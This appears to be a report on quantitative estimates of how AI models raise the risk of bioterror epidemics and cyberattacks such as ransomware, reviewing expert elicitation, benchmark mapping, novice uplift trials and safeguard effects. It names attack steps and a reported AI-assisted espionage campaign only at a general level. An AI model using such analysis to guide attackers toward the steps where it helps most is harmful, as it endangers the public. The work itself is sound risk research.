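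The label on the O row is a more serious problem. The overview tables describe O as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but the calculation uses it as the share who get through. Anyone who took the label literally and rebuilt the model from the summary would get the same total, 0.17%, but with graduates instead of PhDs contributing most of the risk. Checking each group's contribution as well as the total would reveal the mistake.

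### What AI changes in the model

Righetti then supposes that an AI model helps with both laboratory work and planning. The laboratory help is enough to raise the share of graduates who complete a difficult virology task by ten percentage points in a randomised trial. The scenario assumes no safeguards, so it corresponds to the unsafeguarded model in a review.

L rises from 20% to 40% for PhDs, from 1% to 11% for graduates, and from the summary's 0.1% to 1% for others. R doubles for graduates and others, on the assumption that better odds would tempt more people to try. The other inputs stay the same, including O, even though help with planning is half of the scenario. Righetti assumes that the lower natural ability of the people AI has newly made capable roughly cancels out this help.

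The annual chance of an epidemic rises to about 1% (90% range: 0.15% to 12.75%), and expected deaths rise to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). The outside experts and forecasters who reviewed the model gave broadly similar medians. Graduates now account for about 60% of the risk and PhDs for about 20%. Without the doubling of R, the total would be about 0.7%, so much of the increase depends on a guess about motives that laboratory trials can't test.

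This calculation covers only one pathway. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes the security specialists Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson complaining that the field is "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model" and neglects states and larger groups. The criticism would be fair for a safeguard review that used only this calculation. Righetti treats the result as a lower bound on biological risk and says the other pathways need their own analysis.

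### Counting the people who could do it

The number of people with the right education is the best-documented input. For PhDs, Righetti starts with about 2,600 relevant American doctorates a year. Multiplying by 16 gives the number of working-age holders, allowing for fewer graduates in the past and for faded skills. About 60% have enough money, and a factor of 3.5 extends the count to the rest of the world. That makes 87,000, which Righetti rounds to 100,000 and then raises to 150,000 after comparing it with private figures. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* presents it as somewhat reassuring that attacks remain extremely rare even though the United States produces nearly 10,000 biology and biomedical PhDs a year. By Righetti's count, only about 30% of those PhDs teach the relevant laboratory skills, which weakens that reassurance.

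Experts disagree much more about how many of these people could succeed. Olvera reports two experts' estimates for the United States. Matt Sharkey of RAND, a research institute, estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and up to three times as many when the private sector is included. Michael Montague, a biosecurity specialist, started with 400,000 to 700,000 people. He then assumed that one in ten has a rare technical skill, that one laboratory in ten has the right equipment, and that one person in a hundred could work there unsupervised for long enough. That left 40 to 70 people.

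The estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred. But without his last filter, Montague's estimate would be 4,000 to 7,000 people, close to Sharkey's figure for universities. Olvera says that the two disagreed about whether night-time work in a laboratory would go unnoticed and about how hard one technical step is. Laboratory managers could supply evidence on the first point. If the experts had been asked directly how many people were capable, their answers would have shown only that one was far more worried than the other.

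### Why willingness is the hardest quantity

An audit of that kind cannot establish how many people would want to start an epidemic. The obvious source is the record of past plots, which leaves out many that failed. Someone who works on a weapon for two months and loses interest may never be noticed. Police may keep quiet about the plots they stop, and local police in the United States have no general duty to report such cases to the federal government.

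Data on ricin, a poison, suggests how large the gap could be. Public sources list about eight incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some of the specialists Righetti consulted felt strongly that the true rate was above 10 a year, more than 30 times as high. The figures may differ partly because the specialists were talking about people who intend to use ricin, while the public list covers only known incidents. The specialists' figure is also a belief rather than a measurement. Still, if R needed a correction of the same size, the baseline chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% a year to nearly 5%.

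Violence also comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and people with no connection to a group carried out about half of them. Heavy media coverage of one attack can inspire others, so a long-run average may be badly wrong for the 12 months after a model's release. The triggers are hard to predict. COVID-19 does not seem to have made Islamic State or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons, even though it was an obvious potential trigger.

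Even a complete record of past attempts would do little to help experts estimate very small rates. Suppose that no lone attacker has made a capable attempt in 30 years. The chance of this would be 74% if the true rate were one attempt per 100 years, and 97% if it were one per 1,000 years. The quiet period therefore favours the lower rate by odds of only 1.3 to 1, so if two experts' estimates initially differed tenfold, most of that disagreement would remain.

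### Ways of estimating willingness

The table below applies several of Righetti's methods to graduates, using the calculations in the report's appendix. An attempt means at least a month of serious effort.

| Basis for the estimate | Attempts per million people per year | Attempts per year among 20 million graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Records of individuals who sought biological agents | 0.01 | 0.2 |
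| Plots to assassinate American presidents | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| Number of people with extreme beliefs, and how often such people turn violent | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| Survey of experts and forecasters | 0.1 | 2 |
| Value used in the model | 0.03 | 0.6 |

**Incident counts** depend heavily on what counts as an incident. *Going Viral*, an analysis of bioterrorism after COVID-19, uses a database with 107 bioterrorist incidents as of 2017. The database behind the first row lists 48 cases between 1993 and 2024 in which individuals pursued biological agents, and only 13 involved anything other than a toxin. Righetti assumes that half of those 13 cases involved someone with a degree, which gives 6.5 cases in 30 years among 21 million people.

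Few of these people wanted an epidemic. Rose Hadshar went through cases since 1970 for Righetti, looking for attackers who might have chosen an epidemic if the technology had been available. She found six possible cases and one strong one, Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult far too large to count as a lone attacker. The six possible cases were also groups. The count misses hidden plots, but it also includes people who belong on other pathways.

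**Other kinds of violence** provide more data. There have been about six murder-suicides by airline pilots since 1970, a rate of one per 3 million pilots per year, and Righetti thinks epidemic attacks are more than ten times rarer. That factor of ten is a judgement, and the comparison doesn't account for the peculiarities of a biological attack, including the year of work it may require and the risk of killing people on the attacker's own side.

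Righetti considers presidential assassination plots a closer match. There were 32 plots among an average of 175 million adults over nearly 80 years, or one per 430 million person-years. The appendix correctly gives the rate as about one per 400 million, but the main text gives 32 per 400 million, which is about 30 times too high.

The estimate based on beliefs starts with roughly 430,000 Americans whose views, in an extreme form, might justify an epidemic. Righetti got that number partly by comparing the sizes of online forums, where many members may be joking. The method also leaves out people with personal motives, so Righetti treats the estimate as a lower bound.

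Intelligence could fill some gaps in public records, because security agencies know about plots that never became public. They are less likely to know about someone who worked alone, told nobody and gave up, which is a serious omission for this pathway. Outsiders also can't check a secret figure. A developer's records of banned accounts are also flawed, because they include researchers and curious teenagers but leave out people whom the safeguards deterred from asking.

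**Surveys** can draw on all of this evidence, including what specialists know but can't publish. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Their estimates of the share of graduates who would attempt an attack each year centred on one in 10 million and mostly ranged from one in 100,000 to one in 100 million. Two people answered one in 1,000, which would mean 150 serious attempts a year from biology PhDs alone. Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question and treats the survey as an upper bound. Showing respondents how many attempts their rates implied would have helped.

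Specialists disagree about which people are more willing to attempt an attack. Righetti gives PhDs ten times the R of graduates. Four of the model's reviewers argued that technical training goes with a lower risk of radicalisation, and two argued the opposite. If PhDs were only as willing as graduates, the baseline risk would fall from 0.15% to 0.05% a year.

The value for graduates is also doubtful. The model uses 0.03 per million, which is higher than every method in the table except the survey. The appendix's estimate is one in a billion, or 0.001 per million, with an upper bound of 0.02. If R were 30 times lower for both graduates and others, the baseline would fall only slightly, to 0.12%, because most of that risk comes from the PhDs. But the risk with AI would drop from about 1.1% to less than 0.3%, and the added risk would shrink to about a seventh. The figure of 14,000 deaths should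 not be used to decide on a release until that discrepancy is resolved.

Uncertainty about how many people would attempt an attack matters less when reviewers compare safeguards with one another. If attempts in the invented example were ten times as common in all three situations, the safeguards would still remove 87% of the added harm, but the harm left would rise from $35 million to $350 million a year, far above the $50 million limit. The organisers should therefore ask separately how many people would attempt an attack with the unsafeguarded model and what share of them the safeguards would deter. An expert may have good evidence about the second question and almost none about the first.

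## Estimating the chance that an attempt succeeds

Criminals in the invented example succeed in 2% of their attempts without the new model, 6% with the unsafeguarded model and 3% with the safeguarded one. An expert can estimate each rate as a single percentage, or the organisers can split an attempt into steps and ask for the chance of getting through each one. Splitting it shows where the model helps attackers and where the safeguards prevent that help.

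### Multiplying the steps

An attempt succeeds only if the attackers get through every step, so its chance of success is a product:

**P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step *n* | steps 1 to *n* − 1)**

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(step 2 | step 1) is the chance of getting through step 2 among attempts that got through step 1. Suppose the criminals have to get into a company's network, gain control of its main systems, and then cause at least $1 million in losses.

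| Situation | Get in | Gain control, once in | Cause the loss, once in control | Whole attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 20% | 25% | 40% | 2% |
| Unsafeguarded model | 40% | 30% | 50% | 6% |
| Safeguarded model | 25% | 30% | 40% | 3% |

The unsafeguarded model helps most with getting in. The safeguards remove three quarters of that help, but none of the help with the second step, gaining control. The totals alone, 6% and 3%, show that the safeguards work but not that they have this gap.

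The formula gives the wrong result if experts overlook the words "once in". Of 100 attempts without a model, 20 get in, 5 gain control and 2 cause the loss. An expert who thinks every question is about all 100 attempts will answer 20%, 5% and 2%. Multiplying those answers gives 0.02%, which is a hundred times too low. A safer question is "Of 100 groups already inside the network, how many would gain control?"

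A subtler mistake is to estimate the second step for the average group, when only groups that got in reach that step. Suppose half the groups are skilled and get in 35% of the time, while the rest get in 5% of the time. The average is the 20% in the table, but seven out of eight groups that get in are skilled. If skilled groups then gain control 28% of the time and the others 4%, the second step should be 25%. An expert who averages over all the groups will say 16%, which lowers the total from 2% to 1.3%.

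### SaferAI's chain for a ransomware attack

In SaferAI's cyber report of December 2025, Murray and colleagues built nine models of this kind. The scenarios range from an amateur diverting a company's invoice payments to a leading state's hackers stealing weapons designs. Others between these extremes include data theft, ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) and sabotage of power companies. The ransomware and sabotage scenarios each have a small-target and a large-target version, to test whether AI lets attackers take on bigger victims.

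The report gives a full baseline for one scenario, in which groups of about ten people with around $1 million use ransomware against businesses with 75 to 250 employees. The researchers treat 11 of the 14 objectives in the ATT&CK catalogue as necessary steps. They set the chance of success at 100% for two preparatory steps because defenders can do almost nothing to prevent them. The table shows the other nine.

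| Step | Baseline, most likely value | Baseline, 90% range | With the AI of 2025 | With an AI near the top of both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | 25–90% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious software | 50% | 20–90% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% | 76% | 82% |
| Finding the important systems | 85% | 70–95% | – | – |
| Spreading through the network | 65% | 50–80% | 70% | 71% |
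| Gathering data | 90% | 75–95% | – | – |
| Staying in contact with the software inside | 90% | 80–100% | – | – |
| Sending the data out | 85% | 70–90% | – | – |
| Locking files and disrupting the business | 80% | 60–90% | 82% | 84% |
| **Product of the most likely values** | **6.4%** | | **about 10%** | **about 13%** |

Dashes mark the steps for which SaferAI does not estimate uplift because their baseline values are 85% or higher. The last two products use the baseline values for those steps. The figures in the AI columns come from a language model used in place of experts.

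Most of the baseline values are judgements rather than measurements, because attackers rarely publish their failures and companies can report only the attacks they notice. For example, the researchers put the chance of successfully running malicious software at 50%, with a range from 20% to 90%. They considered a figure suggesting that about half of companies have tools that might detect it, and the fact that attackers can try again. Errors in the same direction also compound when the steps are multiplied. If the true value of each of the nine steps were a tenth higher, the product would be 15% instead of 6.4%.

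Records of successful attacks allow a rough check on the product. The baseline assumes that each group makes 200 attempts a year, so a 6.4% success rate gives about 13 successes. The report's sources suggest roughly three to six successful attacks a year per affiliate, meaning a criminal who rents ransomware from its makers. Murray and colleagues treat an affiliate as one person when they use these records, so a group of ten would have 30 to 60 successes a year, and the model's 13 would be too low. Elsewhere they define an affiliate as the whole group, which would have only three to six, and 13 would be too high. Finding out whether the records count successes per person or per group would probably improve the estimate more than asking experts about each step again.

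### Adding AI to the chain

To estimate AI's effect, the researchers needed evidence of what a given AI can do. They considered two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and chose two. Cybench consists of tasks from hacking competitions, along with the time the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real security flaws for which outsiders had earned rewards. The researchers ranked the tasks in each set by difficulty and then asked, for one task after another, what the chance of getting through a step would be if this were the hardest task the attackers' AI could solve.

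Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists approached agreed to take part. They worked only on the scenario in the table, which had ten quantities to estimate at five levels of difficulty, or 50 sets of answers per person. They answered in two rounds, with an online workshop in between. They broadly agreed that an AI limited to the easier tasks would hardly help with getting into the network, while one that solved the hardest could raise the chance of success to nearly 100%. They disagreed much more about spreading through the network. Some argued that an AI able to replace hours of skilled work would help a great deal, while others doubted that it would do better at this step than people already can.

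The researchers put the answers into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each quantity is a box and arrows point to it from the quantities that affect it. Each box holds a probability distribution that depends on the values in the boxes feeding into it. In SaferAI's network, the top boxes hold the hardest task the AI can solve on each benchmark. Arrows lead from them to the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success at each step and the damage, and from there to the annual harm. Entering a harder task at the top changes the estimates below it.

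A computer then runs the network many thousands of times. In each run it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from the distributions fitted to that expert's answers, and multiplies the values. Using one expert per run keeps a pessimist's high answers together instead of mixing them with an optimist's. Apart from this, the simulation treats the quantities as independent once the benchmark scores are fixed, though they may be correlated in real attacks.

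The experts estimated the chance of success at each step given success at the previous step, rather than at all the earlier ones. This shortcut is exact if nobody can reach a step without completing all the earlier ones. But attackers can pursue ATT&CK's objectives in different orders, so this condition may not hold.

With the AI of 2025, the most likely values multiply to about 10% (the bottom row of the table), but the most likely chance of success in the simulation is 1.6%, with a 90% range from 0.4% to 15%. It is lower because the ranges for several steps extend far below their most likely values, and a low value at any one step lowers the whole product. Comparing this 1.6% with the baseline of 6.4% would wrongly suggest that AI makes attackers less likely to succeed. A comparison has to use the same summary statistic on both sides, and SaferAI's main results compare averages.

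### What the nine models predict

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of 2025 raised expected annual harm above the baseline, and an AI near the top of both benchmarks raised it further. The largest increase at the 2025 level was for amateurs sending fraudulent emails, because the estimators expected AI to help them personalise messages and research victims. The chance of success also rose in seven scenarios, though not the same seven. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and no single factor accounted for the increases across the scenarios.

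Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and the wide range for the ransomware scenario supports that advice. With 2025 AI, the 90% range for annual harm runs from about $9 million to $1.7 billion, a factor of nearly 200.

Expected harm fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The language model that supplied these estimates predicted that AI tools would sometimes mislead attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall comes from the shape of its ranges. For quantities without a natural upper limit, the researchers use a distribution whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the baseline runs from 1 to 40 with a most likely value of 10, the average is 13.5. Narrowing the range to between 5 and 15, with the same most likely value, lowers the average to 10 and the expected harm by about a quarter.

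### Language models in place of experts

The nine experts covered only one scenario, so the estimates of uplift in the other eight come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic. The researchers gave it five personas, including a network defender and a malware analyst, and had it give estimates and reasons as each one. One human specialist then checked all the values for implausible ones.

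The team also ran the personas on the experts' scenario to compare their estimates. The language model's success probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage were up to 70% lower. These gaps compounded in the risk model, so the experts' predicted increase in total risk was in some places more than ten times the language model's.

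The close match on probabilities is weaker evidence than it looks because both the humans and the language model saw the baseline value before answering. When a step already succeeds 70% or 80% of the time, the probability can't rise much further, so two estimators can give similar answers without knowing much. Small errors also compound across steps. If the language model's estimates were 6% too low at each of the five steps in the table that have AI estimates, the estimated chance of a successful attack would be 27% too low.

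The human and language model estimates at the 2025 level were also based on different AI capabilities. On Cybench, the human estimates were for an AI that could solve a task that took the fastest team 11 minutes, while the language model's estimates were for an AI that could solve a 43-minute task. The humans predicted more added risk even though they were considering a less capable AI.

The personas agreed with each other more than the experts did, perhaps because all five were the same language model given different descriptions. Their answers also sometimes fell as the AI in the question became more capable, even though a more capable AI could do everything the weaker one could. The experts were sensibly less certain about AI that did not yet exist, while the language model's uncertainty showed no clear pattern. Some of the experts' answers also had faults. One expert gave an uplifted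 value only a third as high as the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

A reviewer could reasonably use a language model to draft step probabilities for people to correct. The model's estimates of attacker numbers and damage need much more caution, because they were far below those of the only human panel available for comparison.

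### An earlier study of malware and test scores

Earlier that year, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) had tried the benchmark method on a single step, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. In their scenario, a criminal group has tricked its way into a large American company and must now develop and deploy malware there. Forecasters in another study had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts estimated how much that chance would rise if the group had full use of an AI model that could solve a given Cybench task.

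The study used five tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5½ hours. The experts met online for two hours in two groups and spent 15 minutes on each task: 7½ to read and answer, 5 to discuss and 2½ to revise. The discussion sometimes led to large changes. For the easiest task, one expert lowered their estimate from 75% to 30%.

The researchers concluded that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. For an AI that could solve all of Cybench, the estimate was 40% to 65%. That range is wide largely because the two groups of experts disagreed. For the fourth task, the three remaining experts in one group gave 55%, 60% and 60%, while the two in the other both gave 33%, so the average of 48% doesn't match any expert's estimate.

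Only five people's answers covered all the tasks. Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted, but two of those could not attend and two left halfway through. The researchers then excluded two more who had misread the question. Some participants felt that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty led them to raise their answer each time.

The figure of 30% to 35% is now out of date. It applied to models such as OpenAI's o1, which could reliably solve tasks that took the fastest human team up to about half an hour. By the autumn of 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was solving 55% of the Cybench tasks that Anthropic tested. OpenAI's Astra, released a year later, can attack well-defended real systems, which is harder than solving a competition task. For a model like that, the relevant estimate is the one for an AI that solves every task. Cybench is also unlikely to distinguish between today's strongest models.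 If so, a method that relies on it would assign them all the same risk.

### From a test score to a real attack

The two groups in the malware study disagreed about what a test score means. The first thought that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an AI that solved hard tasks would help them a lot. The second pointed out that competition tasks are tidy, isolated puzzles, while real malware has to work amid many connected problems, and thought that few criminals know how to use AI well. Murray and colleagues call the distance between a test result and its real consequences the inference gap, and argue that more tests of the same kind won't close it. On the fourth task, the first group's answers would make the expected harm about 1.8 times as large as the second group's would, whatever the values of the other steps.

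The December report has the same weakness, and in some places it is worse. To estimate whether a victim would pay a ransom, Murray and colleagues used Cybench, partly because its cryptography tasks might indicate how well an attacker could lock files. They acknowledge that neither benchmark suits this question, and many of their experts struggled to get from the tasks to an answer. For other steps, too, experts complained that the task they were shown had little to do with what they were estimating. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, although the scenario with the largest increase at the 2025 level depends on fraudulent emails.

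Converting a real model's results into a single difficulty level adds another approximation. The best system with published BountyBench results had solved five of the 47 tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st, counting from the easiest. The researchers added these ranks to get 113, then treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, because ranks 1 to 14 add up to 105 and including the 15th would exceed 113. The real system had solved only two of those 14 tasks, along with three much harder ones, so an estimator who pictured an AI that was reliable on easy tasks was picturing a system with different abilities from the real one.

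SaferAI is working on better indicators, including cyber ranges (simulated networks for an AI to attack), transcripts of AI systems at work, and records of real incidents. The researchers would also like to link each step to several benchmarks, but with five levels on each of two benchmarks, an expert would have to estimate each quantity for 25 combinations instead of five. Trials that compare people's success with and without AI would measure uplift more directly, but nobody can run one with a state's best hackers or with an AI that does not yet exist.

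### The Berkeley proposal

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, also propose using Bayesian networks, but with more kinds of evidence. They would combine benchmarks with red-teaming, studies of current threats and assessments of impact, and update the network as new information arrives. They criticise AI companies' cyber thresholds for relying on capabilities with little connection to specific threats. They think a good threshold should be quantitative so that people can tell when they are approaching it.

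SaferAI links test scores to estimates, so reviewers can ask about an AI that nobody has built yet. The Berkeley approach makes better use of evidence about what attackers are already doing, but someone has to judge how far each kind of evidence should move each estimate. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the Berkeley approach with AI-assisted phishing, for which SaferAI had no suitable benchmark. They do not propose a single definitive threshold.

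Their paper also describes an incident that shows why the extra evidence matters. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. A month later, SaferAI published its espionage scenario, in which the language model slightly lowered several factors for the AI of 2025. Together, these reductions implied a large fall in the expected harm from top state hackers. One campaign can't establish a success rate, and the group may not have been as capable as the one in the scenario. But the attackers chose to give AI most of the work, which is a good reason to doubt that it was hindering them.

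## Estimating uplift with the safeguards in place

Experts can calculate uplift by estimating attackers' chance of success with and without a model, then subtracting or dividing the two figures. In the invented example, criminals succeed in 2% of attempts with no new model, 6% with the unsafeguarded model and 3% with the safeguarded one. Subtracting gives an uplift of 4 percentage points without safeguards and 1 point with them. Dividing shows that the unsafeguarded model triples the success rate and the safeguarded one multiplies it by 1.5.

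The two measures can give opposite impressions, as they do for these two invented pathways:

| Pathway | Success without the model | Success with the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that needs rare skills | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.09 points | 10 |
| Common fraud | 40% | 50% | 10 points | 1.25 |

A tenfold increase can sound more alarming than a 25% increase even when it adds far fewer successful attacks. Over 1,000 attempts on each pathway, the model adds about 0.9 successful attacks on the first, where the increase is tenfold, and 100 on the second, where it is 25%. The first pathway deserves more concern only if each success there does over 110 times as much harm as one on the second.

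The risk formula needs the difference, because it counts extra successes. The ratio is useful when a reviewer applies a trial result to real attacks. Suppose a model raises success at a harmless laboratory task from 5% to 7%, and real attackers, who also have to obtain materials and avoid the police, succeed 0.1% of the time without the model. Adding 2 points gives 2.1%, while multiplying by 1.4 gives 0.14%, 15 times lower. Multiplying makes more sense if the model helps only with the laboratory step, since multiplying the chance of success at one step by 1.4 multiplies the overall chance by 1.4. Multiplying stops working when success is already common, because tripling a 40% chance, for example, would give more than 100%.

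Experts also need to know whether "uplift" means the increase in the success rate or in expected harm. The unsafeguarded model triples the success rate but multiplies expected harm by 7.5, because it also raises the number of attempts from 40 to 100 a year.

### Choosing the baseline

SaferAI's cyber models use a no-AI baseline. Reviewers can also use a baseline of internet access alone, which suits a question about novices who would otherwise rely on search engines and videos. For a single release, companies often use the models already available as the baseline.

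With that last baseline, every release can look harmless while the total risk climbs. Suppose a rule allows a release if it raises attackers' success rate by no more than a fifth over the best model already available. Starting from 2%, ten releases that each use the full allowance bring the rate to 12.4%, more than six times the original. The increases also grow, from 0.4 percentage points for the first release to 2.1 for the tenth.

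Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a recent example of a moving baseline. Beam is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. The company rated its effect on biological, chemical and cyber risks as "Limited", meaning that it makes no material difference relative to comparable open-weight models. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of 13 open models but barely ahead of the next, at 60.7%. All 13 scored at least 48%, above the 31% needed to beat the median human expert. Beam therefore adds almost nothing to the extensive knowledge already available from other open models.

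Reflection AI also ran a trial in which twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open model. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, and one person earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points. The company concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but groups of ten are too small to support that. If a model enabled one novice in five to write a usable plan, there would still be about a one in nine chance that all ten novices in a group failed. The trial also had no group without AI, so it could not measure either model's uplift over using the internet alone.

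The comparison with rivals is useful because holding Beam back would not have removed Kimi K3. Reviewers can keep it and add a second comparison that uses the same baseline for every release, such as the tools available at the end of 2024. In the ten-release example, the second comparison would show the rise from 2% to 12.4%.

### Asking three questions in order

With the attackers, the baseline and the safeguards written on the scenario sheet, the organisers can ask each expert:

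1. Of 100 such attempts using only baseline tools, how many would succeed?
2. If the groups in the same 100 attempts also had the unsafeguarded model, how many would succeed?
3. If they had the safeguarded model instead, how many would succeed?

The answers in the example are 2, 6 and 3. The third should normally lie between the first two, so the organisers can quickly check each expert's answers. An expert who answers 2, 6 and 8 is implying that the safeguards help attackers, and has probably misread something. Experts should see the circumvention-time estimates when they answer the third question.

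A single question about "the effect of the safeguards" would be a poor replacement for the last two questions, because experts who agree on the numbers could still answer it differently. One might say that the safeguards cut the risk by half, because success falls from 6% to 3%. Another might say three quarters, because the safeguards remove 3 of the 4 points of uplift. A third might say 87%, the share of the added harm that the safeguards remove once the change in attempts is included.

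Experts can agree on how much the safeguards reduce attackers' success but disagree on whether the model is dangerous. Suppose one expert estimates that attackers succeed 2% of the time without the model, 2.5% with the model but no safeguards, and 2% with the safeguarded model, while another estimates 2%, 12% and 11.5%. Both think the safeguards lower the success rate by half a percentage point. But the first thinks the model offers little help even without safeguards, while the second thinks it helps enormously and the safeguards barely work. With 50 attempts a year and $50 million of harm per success, the safeguarded model adds no harm on the first expert's figures and $237.5 million a year on the second's.

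Anthropic follows roughly this order for Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model. According to Anthropic's *System Card*, specialists mostly tested an earlier version without the usual safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. They rated its uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biology specialists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemistry specialists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Anthropic then accounted for its classifiers, access controls and other protections, and judged the remaining catastrophic risk from known types of weapon "low, but still not negligible".

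A rating such as 2 or "low" cannot go into the risk formula. Anthropic also says it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place. This saves effort, but it leaves that question without a precise answer, which people will need if the safeguards fail.

### What biosecurity experts expected from safeguards

The 2025 survey by Williams and colleagues, the source of some of the earlier estimates of willingness, also covered risk with and without protective measures. The experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated this chance again, assuming that AI had reached various capabilities, including matching the best of five specialist teams on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems in virology experiments.

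| Condition | Median expert's estimate of annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and DNA-synthesis screening | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are demanding. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, respondents had to assume that the most advanced models must be proprietary, so that outsiders cannot download them, and that developers protect them against jailbreaks. They also had to assume that major economies legally require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

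The safeguards lower the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, though readers of a short summary could easily think the starting point was 1.5%. In the 1.25% scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points of risk and the safeguards remove 0.85 of them, or about 89%.

AI developers can't take credit for all of that reduction. Screening DNA orders would also stop some attackers who don't use AI, so the 0.3% is not quite the right baseline for the 0.4%. If screening alone would lower the risk without the AI capability to 0.2%, then AI would still be adding 0.2 points, twice the 0.1 points implied by the table. Asking for an estimate of the risk with screening but without the AI capability would give the right baseline. The condition about proprietary models is also far from today's situation, since people can already download Beam and Kimi K3, so the 0.4% applies to a world with much stricter rules.

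The 1.5% has a different problem. Most respondents thought AI would not match the best virology team until after 2030. Asking them to assume it had done so by early 2026 would also suggest that AI was advancing faster than they had thought, and they may have raised their estimates partly for that reason. To isolate uplift, a question should ask experts to assume that everything else about AI progress stays as they expect.

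### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers can measure the first two answers directly, at least for harmless stand-in tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on laboratory work, ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and worked without instruction on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

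The organisers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet, and blocked their access to AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. The other 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The trial therefore compared nearly unsafeguarded models with an internet baseline, and did not test how much the safeguards would have blocked.

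Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, but its 95% range is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, because so few people succeeded. A standard calculation from the same counts gives a range of about −10 to +7 percentage points for the difference. Righetti's scenario for the risk of epidemic attacks assumed an AI that raises graduates' success rate by ten percentage points. That is above the range, so the models of mid-2025 probably helped less than the scenario assumed.

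The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The internet group's actual rate was much lower, and they calculate that at that rate the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better at four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. The researchers afterwards fitted a statistical model to all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes with some confidence that there was no large effect. That is reasonable for the models and people in the trial, but there could well have been a modest effect.

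Real attackers might gain more or less from AI than the participants did. Attackers might have months to learn how to use AI well, whereas 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. But the trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which attackers would have to find themselves. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

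### How far off the forecasts were

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict, before the results were known, what share of each group would complete the core tasks. The table shows the superforecasters' and virologists' median forecasts, with differences and ratios calculated from them. The biosecurity experts' medians, not shown, fell between the two.

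| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| **Trial result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **−1.4 points** | **0.8** |

The forecasting error is unlikely to be due to chance. If the true success rate with AI had been 16%, as the superforecasters expected, a group of 77 would have had four or fewer successes less than 1% of the time.

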